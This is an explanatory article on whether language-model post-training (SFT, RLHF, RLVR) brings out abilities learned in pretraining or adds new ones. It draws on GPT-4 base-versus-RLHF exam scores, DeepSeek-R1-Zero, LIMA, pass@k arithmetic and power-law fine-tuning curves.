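# Evidence that post-training elicits rather than adds capability in language models

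## What it means to elicit a capability or to add one

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then uses far less data to make the model follow instructions, satisfy users and reason through problems. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2022 about what post-training does. Some hold that it mostly elicits, or brings out, abilities the model gained in pretraining. Others think it adds abilities the pretrained model lacked, and they point to recent reasoning models, which post-training has made much better at mathematics and code.

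### The stages of training

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives sizes for most of the training stages. The largest model first learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, which produced a base model. Its developers credit this stage with most of the model's knowledge and its general language ability.

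Mid-training came next. The objective was still next-token prediction, but the developers chose the text more carefully. It came to about 1.9 trillion tokens and included long documents, reasoning, code, instruction following, and records of AI agents at work, laid out in the chat format of the finished model. The term is new, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. The paper uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training.

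Post-training proper comes in three main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. People or a stronger model may write these responses. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs is called distillation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs in place of example answers. OpenAI described the steps in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3. Hired labelers wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them. The labelers then compared pairs of the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to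 produce outputs that the reward model scored higher.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with a program. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the program checks each one by comparing the final answer with the right one or running the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that reward cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes.

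The order of training stages differs between post-training recipes. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers first ran reinforcement learning in five separate domains, then merged the five resulting models into one and finished with SFT on 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the pretraining total. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, starts with SFT on 9.01 million samples, continues with six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and ends with RLHF for open-ended quality, which a program can't check.

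Mid-training makes the term "base model" ambiguous. The K2-Horizon developers refer to a "mid-trained base", which has already been trained on worked reasoning and agent transcripts. Their pretraining data also includes roughly 10 trillion machine-generated tokens, so something close to distillation can happen well before post-training begins. If such a model solves a hard problem before any post-training, then post-training did not supply the ability, but it is less clear that ordinary next-token prediction on human text did.

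### What a base model does when asked a question

A base model often does not answer a request. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022), published in Fortune, reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might write more requests of the same sort, one about climate change and one about the big bang. This is a sensible prediction, since a page with one such request may well be a list of them. GPT-4 had the same problem before post-training, when it needed careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions", according to OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement.

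The standard remedy is few-shot prompting, in which the user writes a few solved examples above the real question. For instance, the user might write three English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence with nothing after it. The most likely continuation is now a French translation. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same.

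OpenAI wrote in its 2022 post on InstructGPT that one way to think of the training is that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit with prompts alone. It reasoned that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and so could teach the model little that was new. But while a small amount of data limits how much a model can learn in total, a few hundred well-chosen examples might still teach it the one step it was missing.

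### One hypothesis, three claims

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 examples. Their superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known statement of the eliciting view, holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it which formats to use with people.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the hypothesis lacks definitions of "knowledge" and "capability", and that this caused much of the later disagreement about it. For example, some critics take the hypothesis to imply that a model's score on any task should level off after a little training, so they count every task on which the score keeps rising as a refutation.

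The claim that post-training elicits rather than adds capability combines at least three separate claims. The first is about knowing a fact, such as the formula for integration by parts. The second is about being able to do a task, such as finishing an integral that needs the formula twice. The third is about doing the task reliably, such as 95 times in 100 instead of 5. Each needs a different test. Having the model complete a sentence can show whether it knows the fact. One success in a reasonable number of honest attempts is enough to show that it can do the task. Reliability is a rate, so measuring it takes many attempts.

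Hardly anyone doubts that pretraining supplies most of a model's facts, or that post-training makes models more reliable. The dispute is over whether post-training also adds skills. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tested models on expert analysis of language and literature. The two base models could do almost none of it, although they had presumably been trained on enormous amounts of literature. The paper concludes that post-training is necessary for this competence and adds specific skills. That may be right, but a base model that has the skill could also score near zero if it responds to an exam question by writing more questions. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks the skill or the prompt was unsuitable.

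### Why "it could already do it" needs a budget

A model's output depends on how its tokens are chosen. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the answer can vary between runs. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draws favour likely tokens. An answer that never appears under greedy decoding can be fairly common under sampling.

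The final step of a language model's calculation gives every token a probability above zero, though developers sometimes cut off the least likely tokens afterwards. The model therefore gives some probability to almost any text, including a correct proof of a theorem that nobody has yet proved. If any probability above zero counted as a capability, every base model could already do nearly everything, and there would be no point in asking whether post-training elicits capabilities or adds them. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reject this standard as too weak for that reason. A capability should count only if the model shows it within a number of attempts that somebody could actually make.

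The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem, let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 12% | 64% |
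| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

If a model gives a correct answer with probability 0.01, a single attempt will usually fail, but about 72% of sets of 128 attempts will contain that answer. If the probability is 0.000001, it would take about 690,000 attempts to have an even chance of seeing it.

Such tiny probabilities arise easily, even when the model is capable of every step. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole solution will be right about once in 87 attempts. At 50% per step, it will be right about once in a million. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) builds a framework on the distinction between whether a base model can carry out each component skill on its own and whether complete solutions turn up when one samples from it.

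On a whole benchmark, pass@k is an average over problems, and each problem has its own p, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) stresses. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) reported a model that solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. If p had been 0.288 on every problem, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. So p must have been high on some problems, low on others, and close to zero on the rest. Pass@1 does not show this spread, so two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k curves.

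*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that estimating p from a batch of samples and putting the estimate straight into the formula gives too low a figure on average. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so an underestimate of p lowers the result more than an equally large overestimate raises it. The standard correction is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k from those n that contain at least one success. That share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

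Qu points out a different problem with high values of k. When there are few possible answers, enough attempts will hit the right one by chance. If a contest's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, blind guessing succeeds once in a thousand tries (the middle row of the table), and so "solves" 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts per problem. A high pass@k on such a test is weak evidence of ability unless someone also reads the reasoning.

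### Accessible support

Li and Liu use "accessible support" for the set of behaviours a model can practically produce under finite budgets. These budgets limit the number of samples, the amount of search and optimisation, and how far training may move the model from its starting point. Post-training counts as elicitation if it only makes behaviours inside this set more reliable, and as capability creation if it changes the set to include a behaviour that was previously out of reach.

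In one account, a model's possible behaviours form a landscape. The model produces behaviours in "basins" reliably under ordinary sampling. Behaviours in "tails" are rare in a single attempt but can be found over many. Those behind "barriers" require a long chain of unlikely intermediate steps, as in extended reasoning or work with several tools. The model gives all other behaviours virtually no probability. Moving an answer from a tail to a basin can raise a benchmark score enormously, but it is still elicitation, since the base model would have found the answer with more tries.

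Li and Liu argue that to tell whether training elicited or added a capability, one has to look at where the candidate answers came from. The name of the training method is not enough, though people often treat SFT as imitation, and therefore elicitation, and reinforcement learning as discovery, and therefore creation. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can teach a weaker model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning that samples only from the model and keeps it close to its starting point mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives. Todd Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, similarly argues that distillation and search can bring in solutions from outside, while RLVR without outside exploration mainly reweights the model's own.

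The obvious weakness is that someone has to choose the budget. Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no unique estimator and depends on the base model, the decoding method, the scoring and the compute. Todd Zhou treats a problem as out of the base model's reach if its pass@256 is 0.4 or lower, a success rate of about one in 500 or less per attempt, though he adds that the threshold is not a fundamental constant. By his rule, the 0.01 answer in the table is within reach but the 0.001 answer is not. Someone with a budget of 1,024 attempts would probably count the 0.001 answer as within reach too. Qu ties the threshold to the number of attempts the training algorithm makes, which at least gives a reason for the choice.

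The budget should specify the prompt as well as the number of attempts. *What Broke & Why* describes a model that was learning to use a search tool but produced only malformed queries. Every attempt failed the same format check, so the reward stayed flat. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, which gave reinforcement learning differences in reward to learn from. Strictly speaking, SFT added a capability under that prompt, because the model went from never producing valid queries to sometimes producing them. Yet most people would say that the model had merely learned a format, and a few examples in the prompt might have had the same effect. A claim that a base model "could not" do something therefore means little without the number of attempts and the prompt.

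### Why the question matters for safety

If a pretrained model already has a competence, light training can direct that competence to different ends. Zhou and colleagues included just 13 examples of refusing harmful or toxic requests in their training set, and the resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Leike told Kahn that someone could also very easily teach InstructGPT to be more racist or sexist. Tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, because a poorly prompted model will seem less able than it is. OpenAI says in its *GPT-4 System Card* that it left the base model out of its comparisons because outside experts, whose job was to provoke harmful behaviour, found it hard to use for that purpose. Their difficulty is poor evidence that the model lacked the abilities. And if post-training does create capabilities,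 even a well-prompted test of the base model sets no upper limit on what someone could later train it to do.

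## Exam scores before and after post-training, from GPT-4 to reasoning models

OpenAI gave GPT-4 the same exams before and after post-training and published the scores in an appendix to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The average score changed by 0.3 points, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam performance seemed to "stem primarily from the pre-training process".

### GPT-4 on 28 exams

The comparison covered 28 exams or exam sections that people normally take. Fifteen were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. Others included the LSAT law school entrance exam, the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a self-assessment test for physicians and three sommelier exams.

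OpenAI compared only the multiple-choice questions, because its prompts for essays and other free-response questions probably favoured a model that can follow instructions. The comparison also omits the Uniform Bar Exam, on which the finished GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers.

OpenAI's example of the multiple-choice prompt, for AP Art History, contained five solved questions, each with an explanation that ended in the correct letter, and then the real question. The model wrote its own explanation, of at most 512 tokens, and chose a letter. This is few-shot prompting, the standard way to get answers from a base model.

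These are the four largest gains and the three largest losses, in percent of questions correct:

| Exam (multiple choice only) | Base model | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 | +13.4 |
| AMC 12 | 20.0 | 32.0 | +12.0 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7 | 63.3 | +11.6 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 | +10.0 |
| SAT Writing | 90.9 | 84.1 | −6.8 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7 | 57.8 | −8.9 |
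| AP Microeconomics | 90.0 | 76.7 | −13.3 |
| Average of all 28 | 73.7 | 74.0 | +0.3 |

Individual exam scores changed more than the average did. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, and the typical change was about 5.5 points. In mathematics, the AMC 12 score rose by 12 points, while AMC 10 fell by 4 and SAT Math by 5.2.

The drop on AP Calculus BC is weak evidence that RLHF damaged GPT-4's mathematics, because the exam has 45 multiple-choice questions and 8.9 points is only four of them. If two equally able models differ on ten questions, with one right and the other wrong, and each of the ten is equally likely to go either way, their scores will differ by at least four questions about a third of the time. Most of the single-exam changes could be chance of this kind. The average change is more reliable but still uncertain. If we treat the 28 changes as a random sample, the true average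 effect could be anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about three.

So the comparison is good evidence that RLHF added little to what GPT-4 could already do on exams like these with a suitable prompt. The base model also scored 92.0% on GSM-8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, when its prompt contained five worked solutions. That score is less impressive because OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data. OpenAI also found a minority of the exam questions in its training data. Any answers memorised in pretraining would help both versions and so make their scores more similar.

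The design provides much less evidence about long answers, because a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options and a model can sometimes find it by elimination or a good guess. On the AMC 12, which has five options per question, the base model scored 20%, the same as blind guessing would on average. It therefore showed no skill at hard competition mathematics that RLHF could elicit or damage.

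### Truthfulness and calibration

RLHF did improve GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with tempting wrong answers, often common sayings. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the right answer is yes. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor, while the RLHF model scored much better. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data included TruthfulQA questions, so memorisation may account for part of the gain.

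It seems unlikely that RLHF added the knowledge that old dogs can learn to GPT-4, since the pretraining data presumably included that fact. The data also included the proverb "you can't teach an old dog new tricks" many times, and next-token prediction rewards a model for continuing it. RLHF may simply have made the true continuation more likely than the familiar one.

If post-training only elicits capability that a model already has, a good prompt might achieve the same. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports a test of one such prompt on GPT-3. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave truthful answers 28% of the time, and answers that were both truthful and informative 25% of the time. Adding an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when unsure raised the truthful share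 to 44%, but the truthful and informative share was almost unchanged at 24%. InstructGPT reached 69% on this stricter measure with the plain prompt. The instruction made GPT-3 more cautious but no more useful, though this was only one prompt and a better one might have done more.

The other change was to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. OpenAI measured this on part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, by comparing the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D with how often those letters were correct. The base model was highly calibrated, but its calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

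Two versions of a model can therefore get the same number of questions right while spreading their probability over the options very differently. This matters when drawing many samples, because a model that concentrates its probability on one answer will rarely produce another, even if it used to give the right answer some of the time.

### Earlier results on RLHF and benchmarks

Before GPT-4, the main worry was that RLHF made models worse at ordinary benchmarks, an effect researchers called the "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues found such losses on reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and French-to-English translation, and reduced them by interleaving the RLHF updates with updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. The table gives their results for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on two reading-comprehension tests, scored from 0 to 100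 by how closely the wording of an answer matches the correct one.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | No solved examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Solved examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No solved examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Solved examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

The model trained with both kinds of update lost 12 points on DROP, which also requires arithmetic, when it was given no solved examples, but only 2 points when it was given some. It still had most of the ability that seemed lost and just needed to see what sort of answer was expected. Post-training can hide an ability as well as bring one out, so a lower score afterward doesn't prove that the skill is gone. The model trained with RLHF alone lost more, including 18 points on SQuADv2 even with solved examples, and its losses may have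 been partly real forgetting.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) averaged scores on benchmarks of knowledge, commonsense and text completion in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and found that the effect of RLHF depends on the size of the model. RLHF lowered the scores of small models. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no examples, and the same when it contained some. The data may have suited large models better, because people had given their feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models.

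They also applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The human feedback contained little if any code, so it could hardly have taught programming. The 52-billion-parameter model's score still went up, and it stayed higher when the model had up to 100 attempts per problem. But when they gave the original code model a prompt with a couple of code examples, it did slightly better than the RLHF model. This is stronger evidence for elicitation than GPT-4's exam average, because a prompt matched the whole gain without changing the model's weights.

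Newer models show a similar pattern when developers train them on human preferences. *Index SLM*'s developers trained the small language model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers and no separate reward model. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) shows that this improved writing and open-ended answers but left knowledge and reasoning essentially unchanged. However, the model had already gone through SFT, so the comparison measures only the effect of preference training.

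### DeepSeek-R1-Zero before and after reinforcement learning

Reasoning training gave a very different result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base with RLVR, skipping SFT. DeepSeek suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Skipping SFT also makes the experiment easier to interpret, because the model saw no worked solutions from people or from a stronger model during post-training.

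The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded it for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Each attempt's reward was then compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 are correct, the correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. The model made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each.

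DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for students who do well on the AMC, in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. An earlier version of DeepSeek's paper gave 71.0% for a single attempt, which is the figure in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

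The answers also got longer as training went on. DeepSeek first capped them at 32,768 tokens, then doubled the cap after step 8,200. Answer length and scores both jumped at that point.

Other groups have reproduced the pattern on smaller models. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement learning system, reports that Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B went from near 0% to 50% on AIME 2024. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), researchers trained a range of open base models on only 8,000 problems. One of them, DeepSeek-Math-7B, more than tripled its accuracy after 80 training iterations, while its answers grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200. Training on so few problems probably didn't teach the models much new mathematics, but it could have taught them to use the mathematics they already had in longer chains of reasoning.

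### How much the two scores depend on the setup

GPT-4's base model had solved examples in its prompt. DeepSeek's 15.6% is the first point on a training curve, and DeepSeek's training template described the required format but included no solved examples. A better prompt might have raised the starting score.

*Limite 1B* (2026) shows how much a prompt can change a model's scores. Its developers tested a small base model with four solved examples in the prompt for most tests, then added a single marker that opens a reasoning passage, without changing the weights. The score rose from 3.3% to 15.5% on AIME 2024 and from 3.8% to 23.9% on AIME 2025. On GSM-8K it fell from 80.5% to 46.1%, perhaps because the solved examples were in the style of a different test. The apparent gain from post-training would therefore depend on which of these scores was used as the "before" figure.

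The "after" score is also sensitive to the training recipe. *DAPO* reports that a plain version of the algorithm DeepSeek had used brought Qwen2.5-32B to only 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's own experiment reached 47% and the DAPO method reached 50%. A low score after RLVR therefore doesn't show that the base model couldn't reach a higher one.

The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that had received further reinforcement learning after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15% on competition mathematics, but the retest found no significant improvement over the distilled model. Two other models improved on AIME 2024 but kept little of that gain on AIME 2025, which suggests overfitting to the older problems. Only one, DeepscaleR, improved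 robustly across benchmarks. Distillation had already taught these models long-form reasoning, which left less for reinforcement learning to add.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Its model averaged 71.6 on 12 benchmarks after SFT on data that included worked reasoning, and 73.2 at the end of post-training. But the average covers knowledge exams, competition mathematics and chat, so it could hide a larger change in any one of them.

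### Knowledge exams and multi-step problems

For reasoning models, a single average score would hide the most important difference, between questions that mostly need a fact and problems that need many steps in sequence. A single average made sense for GPT-4, when every exam was multiple choice.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models from Switzerland, allows a comparison of this kind, although it isn't between a base model and a post-trained one. The developers ran each finished model twice, once answering directly and once reasoning at length first. These are the scores in percent, without and then with reasoning:

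| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 70.5 → 74.5 | 76.5 → 77.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.2 → 32.1 | 32.1 → 30.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 → 22.9 | 15.0 → 27.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 → 23.8 | 7.0 → 21.7 |

Long reasoning added 13 to 16 points on each AIME and at most 5 on the other two tests. This makes sense, because reasoning at length helps a model combine what it knows but can't supply a fact it never learned. The larger model scored slightly lower on GPQA with reasoning than without it.

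Knowledge exams test some reasoning as well as memory. MMLU includes mathematics and physics questions that take some working out, and DeepSeek attributed its reasoning model's gains on such exams mainly to questions in science, technology and mathematics. A rise of a few points on MMLU after reasoning training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned new facts.

Later training may add facts through distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open family of models, reports that its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model lagged behind Alibaba's Qwen 3 models on knowledge tasks. The paper attributes this mainly to Qwen 3 having learned from the outputs of Alibaba's largest Qwen model. A larger model usually knows more, and a smaller model can learn some of that knowledge from its answers.

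### The puzzle

RLHF raised GPT-4's average exam score by 0.3 points, while RLVR raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score by 62 points. Part of the difference comes from the tests. GPT-4 could write an explanation of only a few hundred tokens on multiple-choice questions, while DeepSeek's model could, by the end of its training, write over 65,000 tokens on problems with a thousand possible answers. An experiment with GPT-4's design would probably have missed much of RLVR's effect.

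The tests can't be the whole explanation, though. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, and DeepSeek-R1, its finished reasoning model, come from the same base model, but V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024 and R1 scored 79.8%. Because pretraining and the test were the same for both, the difference must come from post-training and from the longer answers that R1 learned to write during it.

If post-training only elicits capability, DeepSeek-V3-Base could already solve most of these problems but rarely did. Its single-attempt score of 15.6% is consistent with that, but also with a base model that would fail most of them even with a thousand attempts at each.

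## Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples

One way to find out how much post-training contributes is to do very little of it. If a base model becomes a good assistant after a tiny amount of training, most of what makes it good was probably there beforehand. In May 2023, Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published the best-known experiment of this kind. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on 1,000 examples without any reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment".

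### What went into LIMA

The 1,000 prompts and responses came to about 750,000 tokens.

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange (question-and-answer sites), science and technology | 200 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 |
| wikiHow (how-to articles) | 200 |
| Reddit stories from r/WritingPrompts | 150 |
| Super-Natural Instructions (language tasks such as summarising) | 50 |
| Prompts and answers by the researchers themselves | 200 |

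The team chose prompts on many topics and responses in a similar style, following the hypothesis that alignment mainly teaches a format. They took Stack Exchange answers with many upvotes and removed any that were too short or too long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They wrote their own responses in one tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

The researchers trained the model for 15 passes over the data. As training went on, it got worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it had not seen, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but the answers it wrote kept improving. So they ignored the prediction score and chose a version from between the 5th and 10th passes, based on its answers to 50 held-out prompts.

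### LIMA against five rivals

A second group of the researchers wrote 230 test prompts, and 70 more came from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. The two groups had been in close contact, and Zhou and colleagues admit that the training and test prompts share some assumptions as a result. This overlap may have helped LIMA a little.

Each system answered each prompt once. Crowd workers then saw LIMA's answer next to another system's and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. Four of the other systems were the April 2023 versions of commercial models: GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard, and DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The fifth was Alpaca 65B, which the researchers made by fine-tuning the same LLaMA base model on 52,000 examples.

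| Rival | LIMA equal or better | Rival better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% | 35% |

LIMA did even better against Alpaca. The results were similar when GPT-4 judged the answers instead of crowd workers, and GPT-4 rated LIMA's answer above its own 19% of the time.

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, rating 25 as excellent, 19 as passes and 6 as failures. Most of the 50 prompts resembled something in the training data, at least in format, so the researchers graded more answers, for a total of 20 to unfamiliar kinds of prompts, such as a request for a stand-up comedy routine. Nine of the 20 were excellent and four failed, which is slightly worse, but the sample is too small to support a stronger conclusion.

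The results on conversation are stronger evidence. Each of the 1,000 examples was a single prompt and response, and in six of ten live chats LIMA stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. The team then added 30 conversations to the training data, trained a new version from the base model and repeated the chats. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations are surely too few to teach a model from scratch to keep track of a discussion, and LIMA already gave excellent replies nearly half the time without them. The extra training therefore mostly made an existing ability reliable, which is elicitation in the strict sense.

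### Diversity, quality and quantity

To see which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model scored higher when trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, which have varied questions, than on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Removing the quality filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered the score by half a point. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data made no difference.

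The flat curve for quantity is the evidence for the hypothesis, but it depends heavily on the grading scale. The descriptions of the six grades cover relevance, clarity, completeness, detail and organisation, but not correctness. To earn a 6, an answer had to be easy to read, with "headings, bullet points, or numbered lists" or something similar. A model can reach its best score on this scale after relatively few examples and still have a lot to learn about mathematics.

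### Style can pass for ability

GPT-4 and LIMA differ in both pretraining and post-training, so GPT-4 may have won most of their comparisons because it had a better base model, because RLHF added something that 1,000 examples didn't, or both. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 is ambiguous in the same way. Alpaca is the only rival with LIMA's base model, and LIMA's win over it shows that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can train a model better than 52,000 machine-generated ones. The team didn't test LIMA on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics or code, so their conclusion that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining rests on the indirect argument that so little data could not have taught LIMA much.

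Asking people which answer they prefer is also problematic, because a crowd worker can see at once whether an answer is fluent and well organised but needs time, and often expertise, to check whether it is true.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, showed how far human ratings like those Zhou and colleagues used can mislead. Many developers were then fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's outputs, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. The Berkeley researchers fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of such data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower.

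The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did on a second try. In one example, ChatGPT and the best imitation model each explain how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. The two answers have the same layout, but the imitation model's is completely wrong.

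The scores on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, show that the content of the imitation data mattered too. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations with ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers in the style of the benchmark | 22 | 27 |

Fine-tuning on general conversations made the models worse at this task, while fine-tuning on 6,000 trivia questions closed much of the gap. Those questions can't have contained many of the test answers, so the training probably taught the models to give short factual answers from what they already knew.

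Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning trains the model to extract its own knowledge, which is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their paper therefore supports Zhou and colleagues' conclusion but undermines the evidence for it, because a model can get a high preference score without becoming more capable.

### Scores that keep rising

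A better test would use tasks with right answers and vary the amount of training data. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on between 100 and 10,000 examples of a single task. The tasks were grade-school mathematics (GSM-8K), programming, instruction following and multi-hop questions, which require putting two facts together. On all of them the score roughly followed a power law:

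P = a · D^(1/b)

Here P is the score in percent, D is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each model and task. The larger b is, the less each extra example helps. These are the constants for Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, along with what they imply for a tenfold increase in data:

| Task | a | b | Effect of ten times the data |
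|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.47 | 7.66 | score × 1.35 |
| Multi-hop questions | 11.54 | 7.77 | score × 1.34 |
| Instruction following (Conifer data) | 31.06 | 11.90 | score × 1.21 |
| Instruction following (Dolly data) | 30.94 | 21.12 | score × 1.12 |
| Programming | 27.14 | 23.43 | score × 1.10 |

In mathematics, the formula gives a score of about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after the full 7,500, with no sign of a plateau at 1,000. The programming curve is much flatter, rising from 33% at 100 examples to 40% at 10,000, which is closer to what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. However, the formula can't hold outside the range of the experiment. It gives a score of zero with no examples, whatever the base model can do, and a score of 100% in mathematics with about 280,000.

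The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each wrong answer for format errors, reasoning errors and, in mathematics, arithmetic errors. Format errors had nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data. The researchers also report that the total number of mistakes tracks reasoning errors more closely than format errors (r² of 0.98 against 0.93 in mathematics). These correlations come from only four versions of the model, so they add little to the curves.

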